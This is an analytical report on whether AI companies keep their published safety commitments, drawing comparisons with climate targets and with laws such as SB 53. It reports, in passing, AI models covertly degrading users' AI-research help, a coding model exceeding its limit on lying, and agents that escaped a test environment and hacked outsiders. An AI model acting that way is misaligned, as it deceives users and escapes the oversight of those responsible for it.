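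The word "expect" matters because benchmarks show a faster trend only in finished models, after the research behind them is over. Here Anthropic applied its rule earlier than its measurements required, the opposite of what OpenAI and xAI did with theirs. Some outsiders still thought it was late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 9 November that Ajeya Cotra of METR had written that the threshold looked "already" crossed, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. The heading of the section on automated research in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

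Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind the determination, named the future models, or said how much acceleration it expects and when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages by 12 November, so a tracker who watched only those pages would have missed it. In the same filing, Anthropic deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The previous day's system card suggests that the newest model had not been designated, though the deletion could easily be read as a designation.

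The policy lists steps Anthropic plans to take at the threshold, including recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and carrying out systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

The stricter promises leave more room for interpretation. Compulsory outside review and both promises to delay apply only to models above the threshold, and Anthropic has met the threshold as a company but has not named a model that meets it. These promises therefore either do not apply yet, on a narrow reading, or have applied since 10 November, on a broader one. Before Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, trackers should ask which reading it uses and save the answer.

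## Whether being tracked makes companies keep their word

Trackers can ask Anthropic which reading of its threshold it uses, but the company has little reason to answer unless silence costs it something. The case for tracking depends on that kind of pressure, and it has three premises:

1. When a company breaks or weakens a promise, somebody outside the company notices.
2. Being noticed costs the company something, such as staff, customers, investors or goodwill with regulators.
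3. The company avoids that cost by keeping its promises, and not by making fewer or vaguer ones.

If one of these is false, a tracker is still useful as a record, but it won't improve companies' behaviour. Climate researchers have measured who notices a missed target and what consequences follow. There is less measurement of how companies respond and more argument, much of it from people inside or close to AI companies.

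### Whether anyone notices

Hardly anyone noticed when companies missed their 2020 emissions targets. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, journalists covered three missed targets and none of the targets that disappeared, but they covered every firm that put out a press release about meeting its target.

Firms that got more media coverage on greenhouse gas issues met their targets more often, and fewer of their targets disappeared. Failures and disappearances were also rarer in countries with a freer press. We would expect this pattern if tracking makes companies keep their word, but the firms that journalists write about may differ in other ways, such as size or budget.

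AI companies are easier to watch in one respect, because there are about a dozen safety frameworks to read rather than thousands of targets. But outsiders notice some changes much more than others. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and this weakened its promises more than the White House commitments going missing from its website, but got far less attention.

### What a missed climate target cost

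Jiang and colleagues looked for a penalty in four places: the stock market, shareholder proposals, media sentiment and environmental ratings.

The researchers measured the stock market's reaction using abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given how the rest of the market moved. If the market rises by 1% and a share that usually moves with it falls by 2%, its abnormal return is -3%. They added up these differences over three days around each date when investors could have learned a target's outcome: the release of CDP's data, the company's sustainability report, and any media article. They found no significant reaction in prices or trading volume when targets failed.

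For the other three measures, they compared the change at firms that missed their targets with the change at firms that met them. If one firm missed its target and its environmental score rose from 60 to 62, while another met its target and its score rose from 70 to 73, the estimated effect of missing the target would be -1. They again found no significant penalty overall. The only exception was that the rating agency MSCI gave significantly lower environmental scores to firms that missed unambitious targets.

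They also tested four other explanations for the missing penalty. Investors might have reacted earlier, to progress reports. They might have forgiven companies for missing ambitious targets, blamed the pandemic, or cared about emissions only in some industries. None explained the result.

With only 88 failed firms, the study could have missed a small penalty. Almost nobody knew about the failures, so it mostly measures the penalty for failing unnoticed. It can't show what would have happened if a tracker had publicised all 88.

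After firms announced their 2020 targets, media sentiment and their environmental scores from two rating agencies improved significantly, although their share prices did not. The media covered the announcements of 89 firms but the outcomes of 51. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise and lose nothing measurable by breaking it, which Jiang and colleagues call an opportunity for a "free lunch".

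They found that firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance. These firms may have noticed that nobody checked, or the cleanest firms may have set their targets first.

### FedEx and Kraft Heinz

Journalists covered three of the failures, but only those of FedEx and Kraft Heinz made the headline of an article. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies received shareholder proposals on environmental issues the following year.

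This is what we would expect to see if publicity hurt companies, but it is weak evidence. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 1.5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market. Over twelve trading days, such moves add up to about 5.2% (1.5 times the square root of 12). Falls as large as FedEx's would then happen by chance in about one in five twelve-day periods, and falls as large as Kraft Heinz's in about one in seven. If the two falls were independent, the chance of both would be about 3%. But the main tests used a three-day window rather than this longer one, and any other company news in those twelve days would also have moved the shares. Large companies also receive shareholder proposals for many reasons.

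If the falls were real, they raise another problem, because both companies had admitted failing. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish candid firms more than those that hide their failures. A tracker can reduce that risk by giving a missing result at least as much prominence as an admitted failure.

When a company is open about its difficulties, other firms can also learn from them. After FedEx explained that it was short of sustainable aviation fuel, among other obstacles, several news and industry articles discussed the problem.

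### What a broken AI promise costs

Nobody can run the same test on Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its pause pledge, because the company's shares did not start trading until 19 November.

Staff may be a more important source of pressure than investors. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic uses recruitment to spread good practices. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, a company that drops a well-known safety promise should lose recruits too. However, this is the chief executive's own account, and it doesn't cover what happens when a company abandons a practice.

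Anthropic appears to have lost goodwill. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares started trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over AI safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The protesters' main complaint was that the company uses AI to build more capable AI, so not all of this opposition should be attributed to a broken promise.

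Investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Criticism of the company for not keeping its pledge didn't stop it from raising money, though the offering might have raised more if Anthropic had kept the pledge, or less if investors had expected it to pause.

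### Fewer, vaguer or quieter promises

A company can avoid criticism for breaking promises by not making them, or by making them privately. In climate policy, the second practice is called greenhushing. A company sets a climate goal but keeps quiet about it, often to avoid accusations of hypocrisy. Greenhushing is hard to measure because researchers can't count goals that companies don't disclose.

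All 1,041 firms had reported their 2020 targets to CDP, but the researchers found press releases announcing them from only 23. Most firms told the investors who use CDP's data and made little effort to tell anyone else. Some may have feared scrutiny, and others may have thought a routine target wasn't news.

Companies have kept making climate promises despite growing scrutiny. The Net Zero Tracker records far more net-zero targets than it did in 2020, but few of them meet its minimum requirements. Outsiders can't easily check most of these promises, so vague promises look like a bigger problem than companies declining to make any.

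When someone suggested a "wall of shame" for AI companies that retreat from their safety promises, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objected that it would discourage companies from making promises specific enough to break. He added that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any.

As a fix, another commenter proposed a table of things AI companies should do. Each company would be marked black if it had never promised to do them, orange if it had promised, and green if it was doing them, so a company would always rate better for making a promise than for staying silent. Stein-Perlman thought this was progress but not enough, since nearly all the promises were too vague and statements about the future are easy to make. He considered it more useful to judge how well a company was preparing for the risks than whether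 it complied with its own policy.

His objection is convincing against a list of only broken promises, but less so against the coloured table, where a company gains nothing by staying silent. The table's remaining weakness is that a vague promise would get the same orange as a firm one, so companies would have a reason to write "may" instead of "will". A separate field for the strength of each promise would show the difference, but trackers can't make a company care about it.

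Anthropic's rewrite only partly fits the objection that tracking pushes companies toward vaguer commitments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". He blamed competition rather than tracking. The Roadmap also sets goals with dates, so Anthropic didn't simply make its commitments vaguer.

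### The pressure to declare a model safe

Holden Karnofsky thinks strict pledges can make a company less honest with itself. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues roughly that if Anthropic had found under its old policy that a model crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have needed safeguards that nobody could build in time, such as protecting the model's weights from the most capable states. The only alternative was a pause, potentially for years. He thought a pause by one company would do little good, because others would carry on and the evidence of danger would be too ambiguous to persuade governments. So, in his view, the people assessing a model knew that finding it had crossed such a threshold would badly damage the company for little benefit to anyone.

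He also thinks that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they tend to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. He would like outsiders to ask whether a revision is good instead of presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. A tracker that lists weakened promises encourages that presumption, so it should record the company's reasons next to each change.

Karnofsky's post also contains some of the best evidence that public promises work. He credits the old policy with getting many teams with other priorities to do the work that made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. After Anthropic published a report on those safeguards, colleagues who wanted to change something would point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep the pressure on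 even without the threat of a pause.

This is testimony from a supporter of the new policy about his own employer. Oliver Habryka disputed it, saying that someone with about ten hours could still jailbreak practically any model, though he said he hadn't studied the question for long. He had also predicted that Anthropic would change its security requirements before it had to meet them, because he thought they were unachievable. He said employees dismissed this prediction, and some people made plans assuming the company would succeed. Trackers usually wait until a promise is due, but here it would have been more useful to ask early on whether Anthropic was likely to meet the requirements.

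In his argument about pressure, Karnofsky describes a problem that arises because the company that would lose out from a pause also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. That is a reason to let someone else decide, which Anthropic could have done while keeping its pledge.

Karnofsky favours outside review but thinks it is hard to do well. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could damage the company with an unreasonable verdict that it couldn't rebut without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also scarce. Many of Anthropic's employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to them, and government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies. These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully, but they don't make the company better at judging itself.

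The events of November 2026 are consistent with both sides. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research five days after METR published its assessment. Outside scrutiny may have encouraged the declaration. But under the new policy, meeting the threshold no longer triggered a general duty to pause, and Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest without one. Anthropic had changed the consequences of meeting the threshold and invited outside scrutiny in the same year, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

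### Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic really was, just after someone leaked a draft AI bill that the company had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had defended the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino was willing to fix details but hadn't acknowledged the central problem.

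Calvin listed nine complaints, and Amodei answered them at length on X. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises both sides:

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing the company's own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business, which began before he called for a slower pace |
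| The new Responsible Scaling Policy without the pause pledge; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | He takes responsibility and agrees that the company could have handled these better |

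Amodei also offered his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. It included supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and putting strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Amodei wrote that such decisions "far outweigh" Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

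The exchange is evidence that public criticism can get a detailed answer from a chief executive within days. Few of the companies that missed climate targets ever gave one. The exchange is less encouraging about whether criticism makes companies keep their commitments. Amodei conceded the points about what Anthropic had said and lobbied for, and the company had already walked back the letter to Congress. In response to the two complaints about its safety policies, he defended the changes and did not offer to restore anything.

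His main argument was also a kind of total score, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't change what happened to the pause pledge.

### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped that pledge, Amodei announced several delays. News reports tended to merge them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, treats the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but in the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces, Amodei applies them to training. He described three decisions:

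- **Releases:** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. He gave no end date.
- **Training:** It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.
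- **Internal use:** It limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He presented all the company's steps as voluntary and wrote that it hoped to "formalize" them over time, so they don't restore the pledge.

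The delays suggest that companies sometimes hold back even when no published promise forces them to. Outside pressure may work with or without a promise, since the delays followed METR's assessment, the protests and an election in which voters had turned against AI companies. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic had acted to hold itself to a higher standard, but outsiders can't test that explanation.

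Trackers also can't easily confirm that the training delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that faking a delay so publicly would be egregious enough for an employee to expose it. Dated records of when Anthropic had planned to start and when it did start would settle the question. METR, SecureBio and Accenture, which now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access", may be able to see those records. When Anthropic resumes general releases, trackers should look for evidence that its classifiers have improved, because that was the condition it set for ending the release pause.

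Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%. As with FedEx, this is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise does suggest that a company can announce a delay without losing its investors' support.

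### Which companies changed course after criticism

Outsiders have got explanations from several AI companies, but very few reversals:

| Company | What outsiders objected to | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hidden limits on requests about AI development, June 2026 | Made the limits visible and apologised |
| Anthropic | Removal of the White House commitments from a web page, 2025 | Called it unintentional and promised a fix |
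| Anthropic | End of the pause pledge, February 2026 | Defended the change |
| OpenAI | Missing safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex | Explained its reading in the model's system card and promised clearer wording |
| Google | No published risk tests for the updated Deep Think | Gave two different explanations |
| xAI | A coding model that exceeded its limit on lying | Argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models |

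OpenAI belongs here only partly, because it disclosed the problem itself before critics took it up.

The clearest reversal began with the release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it would pass sensitive requests about subjects such as biology to a weaker model and tell the user. But the system would alter requests for help with developing new AI models so that users got worse help without knowing. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that users accused the company of trying to suppress competition. Anthropic quickly made the refusals visible and told Wired that it had "made the wrong trade-off".

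In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that its safeguards would not covertly alter answers. Two months later, some users complained that Claude was again quietly spoiling their AI research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus's reply that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

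Both statements can be true. A limit built in during training never triggers the notice that users see when Claude switches to another model, so Anthropic could literally keep its promise about visible refusals and still give some users weaker help without a warning. Wright found it unclear whether the complaints were related to the documented safeguards, so the fair label for the promise is "impossible to verify".

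It may matter that the June complaints came from paying customers, who objected to a hidden limit on a product they used every day and could take their work to a competitor. Researchers and campaigners who object to a weaker safety policy usually lack that leverage. In July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its retreat from the pause pledge. The company has since delayed releases and training but has not restored the pledge.

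## Laws that require companies to publish and explain changes

If a law requires an AI company to publish its safety framework, follow it and explain important changes, the company can be fined for making such changes without explanation. Without such a law, it can ignore its critics without breaking any rule. California's SB 53 has imposed these duties since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will impose them from 2027 and Illinois's SB 315 from 2028. The EU relies on a code of practice that gives regulators more information than the state laws do but gives the public less.

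### How a silent revision breaks the law

SB 53 places its strictest duties on a "large frontier developer", which is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must:

1. Publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. It has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside evaluation and the security of model weights.
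2. Comply with that framework.
3. Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if it makes a "material modification".
4. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.
5. Make no materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

The second and third duties each cover a gap in the other. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release. On 1 March the company privately drops the requirement, and in May it releases a model that no outsider has tested. The company must disclose the lack of outside testing in the report it publishes with the model. If the requirement still stood in May, the company failed to comply with its framework. If the company had changed the framework, it missed the 31 March deadline for publishing the change. Outsiders can tell that the company broke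 the law without knowing which of the two happened.

This works less well during the 30 days a company has to publish a change. If the company releases the untested model on 10 March and publishes the change on 31 March, it has met the deadline. It also broke its framework if the published text still applied on 10 March, but the statute leaves open whether the unpublished text had already replaced it. Anthropic's own rule for its RSP is stricter and requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

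The legislature did not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The situation test from earlier in this report would be one way to decide whether a change is material. The statute also requires only "a justification for that modification", so a company that rewrites its whole framework could argue that one general explanation is enough. OpenAI gave such an explanation in April 2025 but left several changes out of its log.

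SB 53 does not require companies to keep old versions of their frameworks online, and Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the one it publishes under the law. Anyone tracking changes therefore needs their own copies, even of documents that the law makes public.

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for companies that break these rules, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. It excuses a misleading statement if the statement was an honest mistake and reasonable, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that misreads its own framework in good faith could therefore still be liable, though the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

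### How the rules differ

| Rule | Framework duty | Explaining a change | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Public, within 30 days, if material | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Public, within 30 days, if material | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2028 | Public, within 30 days, if material | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
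| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign it | To the regulator, within five business days, for every update | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying AI Act |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's law requires companies to describe how they "approach" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, so a vague framework that satisfies California's law might not satisfy New York's.

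New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer it. The office can write further rules, including one requiring companies to send it their frameworks. If it adopted that rule, the state would hold a dated copy of every version, which would be better evidence than copies saved by volunteers.

Illinois goes further by requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York does this. California legislators dropped a proposed requirement for audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

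The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the yearly audit works:

1. The company hires an auditor with expertise in AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can restrict copying and note-taking.
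3. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", and describes any material deviations and the reasons for them.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers the company's duties to follow its framework and to publish and justify material changes. An auditor should therefore be able to compare the rules staff worked under with the text on the website, which no outside tracker can do. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, a weakness it shares with the White House accord, but it lets the Attorney General seek a fine if the company fails to have one done.

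### The EU's private change log

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most demanding rule on changes. Signatories must include a change log with every update to their framework, not only material ones, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. At least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, they must also assess whether they have followed the framework and record each failure and the reason for it.

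The regulator, the AI Office, gets access to the unredacted framework and each update within five business days of the company's final approval. Signatories publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, so the public may get nothing. They can also remove commercially sensitive details from what they publish. If a company weakened a testing rule that appears only in the full text, the AI Office would know within a week or so, while someone comparing the public summaries might never find out.

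Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, which is one way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding obligations. A missing change log therefore wouldn't automatically lead to a fine. The AI Office's power to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The possible fines are far larger than in the US. In spring 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. Three per cent of that would be nearly $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

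### What climate rules require when a target changes

IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023, requires companies to disclose and explain any revisions to a climate target and to report their performance against each target. If Finnair had been subject to the standard in 2020, when it left out its 17% target and presented new ones, it would have had to report its progress on the old target and explain the change.

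The board can't impose the standard, so it is mandatory only where a government or stock market regulator adopts it. Australia has required its largest companies to report under a local version for financial years starting from January 2025, and Turkey has required the same of larger companies since 2024. Japan and Hong Kong are phasing in their own versions. The EU has separate standards. The United States has no federal equivalent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in 2025.

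It's too early to know whether IFRS S2 stops targets from disappearing. Jiang and colleagues found that more firms let their targets disappear in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, but they studied targets that ended in 2020, before the standard existed. A company that abandons a target might also argue that it hasn't "revised" anything, although the duty to report performance makes that harder to defend.

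The AI laws are less specific than IFRS S2, which requires a company to explain changes to each target. SB 53 requires an explanation for a modification of the framework as a whole. An AI rule equivalent to IFRS S2 would make a company list every commitment it had weakened or removed and give a reason for each. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it stopped promising to test fine-tuned models.

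### Two documents at each company

All these duties apply to the framework that a company publishes to comply with the law, which may not be the one it is known for. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes the Frontier Compliance Framework as the company's compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, and the RSP as its "voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework similarly distinguishes itself from the Preparedness Framework.

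| Document | Subjects | Main promises | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP (voluntary) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Safeguards tied to thresholds, regular Risk Reports, delay in two situations | Board approval, publication by the day of the change, a log of every change |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Risk tiers, with an explanation of the company's approach to safeguards | SB 53's 30-day rule; a change log, but no earlier texts online |
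| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No deployment at "High" without sufficient safeguards; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Review at least once a year; an incomplete change log in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | No deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | Material changes and reasons in a public log within 30 days, after review by company lawyers; two board-level bodies see them |

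In both pairs, the legal document covers more subjects but commits the company to less. OpenAI's legal document uses the Preparedness Framework's definitions for biological weapons almost word for word, with "High" becoming Tier 2 and "Critical" becoming Tier 3. But it omits the promise to halt development at the top level. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area, and it applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company.

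These differences would have mattered in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published about three months later, has no equivalent of the disputed rule on safeguards against misalignment. If the same thing happened now, an Attorney General who relied only on the legal document would have little to enforce.

OpenAI maintains a Safety and Security Framework for the EU but publishes only a summary of it, the Frontier Governance Framework, so outsiders can't compare versions of the full text.

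SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic made its largest change and dropped its pledge to pause. But the pledge was in the RSP, not in the document Anthropic had designated for the law. The 30-day rule would have made little difference, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons at once. If the RSP had been its legal framework, though, Anthropic would also have had a legal duty to follow it, and the Attorney General could have sought a fine for any failure to follow the old text while it was still in force.

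Companies may not be able to keep their voluntary safety policies legally separate from the frameworks these laws require. New York and Illinois define a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP and the Preparedness Framework fairly well. An Attorney General could argue that a company doesn't get to choose which of its documents counts. No court appears to have ruled on this. SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that claimed to be applying a safeguard from its voluntary policy, knowing that it wasn't, could break the law even though the policy isn't its legal framework.

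### Who should write the standards

The Midas Project regards the two-document pattern as a way to avoid accountability. Gallagher notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then, just before the law took effect, published a thinner document with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. The detailed promises therefore stay voluntary, and only vague ones can be enforced. Gallagher also considers the fines too small to deter anyone and sees nothing to stop a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient. Audits wouldn't solve this, in this view, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with an easy-to-follow document.

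OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and sometimes goes beyond the law. It says the framework may define catastrophic risk differently and applies regardless of how much computing power OpenAI used to train a model. The point about computing power has some merit, because only the Preparedness Framework would cover a dangerous model trained below the legal threshold. Anthropic likewise describes the RSP as its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" regulation.

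The companies may also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate policy to avoid legal risk, though neither gives this reason in these documents. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so every extra promise in the framework adds risk. If lawmakers banned the practice, companies might move their stricter commitments into the framework, or they might delete them.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength. In Gallagher's summary, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. OpenAI's history supports this, because its 2023 rule tying testing to growth in computing power was out of date within two years. A legislature that had copied the rule into law might still be trying to amend it.

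But this argument is much weaker against rules on how companies change their own promises than against putting particular tests into law. A duty to keep old versions online, or to list each weakened commitment with a reason, wouldn't go out of date when someone found a better way to train a model.

Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, and proposes that independent experts write them. In US accounting, a nonprofit board writes the rules under the SEC's oversight, and companies can't choose the rules their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, with the government setting goals and licensed private bodies competing to develop the methods. No such body exists yet. But in March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for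 safety frameworks.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No regulator or court appears to have found that a company broke any of these laws by silently changing its framework or failing to follow it. The duties in New York and Illinois haven't started. The EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months and may not have enough people to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

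The closest thing to a case under SB 53 is the Midas Project's claim in February 2026 that OpenAI broke the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group can't take the claim to court itself, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

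Bonta may have chosen unfair competition law for practical reasons. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while he is also asking for court orders that would change what OpenAI does. Unfair competition law also covers deceptive statements to the public, whether or not they appear in a framework. It therefore still applies if a company moves a promise out of its framework, though a violation becomes harder to prove.

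*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states also seeking answers about the breach. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. Trackers should follow the suit closely because the evidence could include internal records that OpenAI would not otherwise publish.

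### What a securities filing adds

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its business and risks in filings with the SEC. Describing a safety policy in a filing differs in two ways from publishing the same words on a website.

The SEC publishes companies' filings in its own database, and a company corrects a filing by submitting an amendment, which leaves the original in place. Few company websites keep such a clear record. Zinner could therefore follow how Anthropic's statements about its research threshold changed from one version of its prospectus to the next.

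Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration document contains a materially false statement, and they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. For statements made after the offering, they usually have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The risk of being sued gives companies' lawyers a reason to check the wording, which can make it more accurate but also vaguer.

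Securities law protects investors, so a change to a safety policy matters only if a reasonable investor would care about it, and no rule makes such a change reportable in itself. A company can also warn that it "may" revise its policies, which is true whether or not it does. The most useful comparison will be between Anthropic's prospectus and its first annual report, which should appear in early 2027. If their descriptions of the company's threshold or its plans to delay models differ, both versions will be on the public record.

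## How to detect silent revisions of AI safety policies

An AI company can change its commitments in securities filings and other documents while its safety framework stays the same. A tracker therefore has to save many documents from each company, and comparing their versions produces far more differences than most people would want to read. Deciding which differences alter a promise and whether the company disclosed them is harder, and readers of web archives have to do this themselves.

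### What to monitor

METR's index of published frameworks is a good place to start, but it covers only the first row of this list:

| Document | What a change there can reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and page of past versions | New wording, or a new file under an old version number | Meta's replaced file, described below |
| Compliance documents written for a law | Promises that moved out of the framework | Anthropic's commitments on security audits |
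| Transparency pages | Promises that the company no longer displays | Anthropic and the White House commitments |
| Usage policies and terms of service | What customers may do with the models | Anthropic's reorganised rules of November 2026 |
| System cards and risk reports | How the company reads its own rules | OpenAI's reading of its safeguards against misalignment |
| Release notes and launch posts | Models that arrive without a system card, and one-off promises | Google's updated Deep Think |
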